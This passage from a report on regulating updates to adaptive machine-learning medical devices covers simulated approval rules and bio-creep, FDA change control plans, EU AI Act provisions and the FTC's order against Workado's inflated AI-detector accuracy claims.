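| Compare with the latest version | 71.7 | 80.1 | 86.0 |
| Compare with all approved versions, and limit bad approvals | 78.0 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
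| The same, with more approvals allowed after proven improvements | 78.0 | 79.9 | 84.2 |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. The rule that compared proposals with the latest version accepted about ten versions, counting the original, and performance fell seven points. Comparing proposals with the original prevented this, but a system that had improved a lot could still lose all of its gains, because it would be as good as the original. In the second simulation, systems updated under this rule ended about five points below those updated under rules that also considered later versions.

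The last two rules in the table require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. If the tests make no errors, no approved version can be more than five points below the best earlier one on either measure. The first of these rules also keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a sliding window of time below a set limit, here 0.2. Both rules test an update only on data that arrive after the developer proposes it, so the developer can't have fitted the model to those data.

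As the last column shows, when more data made almost every new version better, approving everything gave the best average performance, because the stricter rules delayed updates until there was proof of improvement. The difference had nearly disappeared by the end, when every rule that allowed updates had reached about 95%.

The stricter rules' guarantees assume that the patient population doesn't change, or at least that an acceptable update stays acceptable. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population in which two versions kept alternating as the better one. The rule that limits bad approvals ended at 63%, while the original version, without updates, was at 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this gap and notes that earlier methods control errors only if the data always come from the same distribution. This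 is a serious restriction because a changing population is one of the main reasons to update a system.

Feng and colleagues also found that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, and an automatic rule could approve updates in between.

### Change control plans in the United States

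Feng and colleagues were responding to a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that has since become policy. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. The plan lists the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. Its recommendations don't bind manufacturers.

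FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) addresses both statistical problems. It recommends comparing each new version with the original device and the last modified version, and describing the cumulative impact of all planned changes. It also recommends keeping test data separate from training data. A manufacturer that plans to reuse test data should explain how it will avoid learning too much about them. If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must not implement the update under the plan.

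Comparing each update with both the last version and the original would still permit some bio-creep. Suppose a device improves from 80% to 90% accuracy and then loses one percentage point in each of ten updates. If a one-point loss is permitted, every update passes both comparisons, since accuracy never falls below the original 80%. Comparing each update with all approved versions, as Feng and colleagues propose, would stop the decline at 89%.

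FDA also asks manufacturers to justify their choice of reference standard, the procedure that determines each patient's true condition for the test. They should estimate the standard's uncertainty and consider whether its errors might coincide with the device's. This examines part of the proxy assumption. But a device can agree better with expert diagnoses without making patients healthier, because their health depends on what doctors do with the result. Comparing the device with the reference standard also doesn't test whether the device's inputs omit something that would change the best decision.

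One update under such a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and be shown to be not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

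The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how they will monitor a device after release and whether they can return it to an earlier version. The FDA's existing system for reporting adverse events is poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in performance. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026) cites a review of 943 reports on devices that use machine learning, which found that distribution shift can't be reported through the system because it isn't an adverse event. Each report describes harm or malfunction in a particular case, but a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is visible only across many cases.

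The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI-based devices in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The paper covers monitoring after release, including monitoring of the underlying general-purpose model, but sets no current requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

### Systems that continue to learn under EU law

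The EU AI Act has binding rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

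Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues report that the EU does not yet have an equivalent of FDA's plans, and that it remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to require reassessment. They also criticise the US and EU frameworks for not specifying which measurements, and at what values, should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version.

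The EU rules therefore take feedback loops into account and require evidence from actual use, which a test before release can't provide. But a provider could still use a misleading measure, such as the AUC in the radiotherapy example, to monitor a system throughout its lifetime.

Afdideh and colleagues built a prototype that turns such rules into automatic decisions, and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis. After data from another hospital was added to the training set, one retrained version had a sensitivity of 70.2%. The prototype sent it for clinical review because this was 2.1 points below the original model's 72.3%. The previous version had reached 80.9%, though with more false alarms, and a comparison with only the original model doesn't show this 10.7-point drop. The prototype's drift score detects only changes in inputs, so it would also miss concept shift.

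### The Workado order

Outside medicine, a company may not need approval for each version, but it can still be liable for what it advertises. Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and that the company had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing effectively.

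The FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order against Workado. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the order to 28 August 2025. Any claim Workado makes about the effectiveness of such products must not be misleading, and the company must have competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

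The deciding issue in the case was the population the claim covered. Evidence about academic writing can't support an accuracy figure for blog posts, however large the test. The order binds only Workado, and it doesn't prescribe any particular test of proxies, representations or updates. For an adaptive product, its timing requirement may be the hardest to meet. If a company keeps advertising an accuracy figure while it releases new versions, evidence about last year's version supports this year's advertisement only if the company can show that the updates since then have not lowered accuracy.
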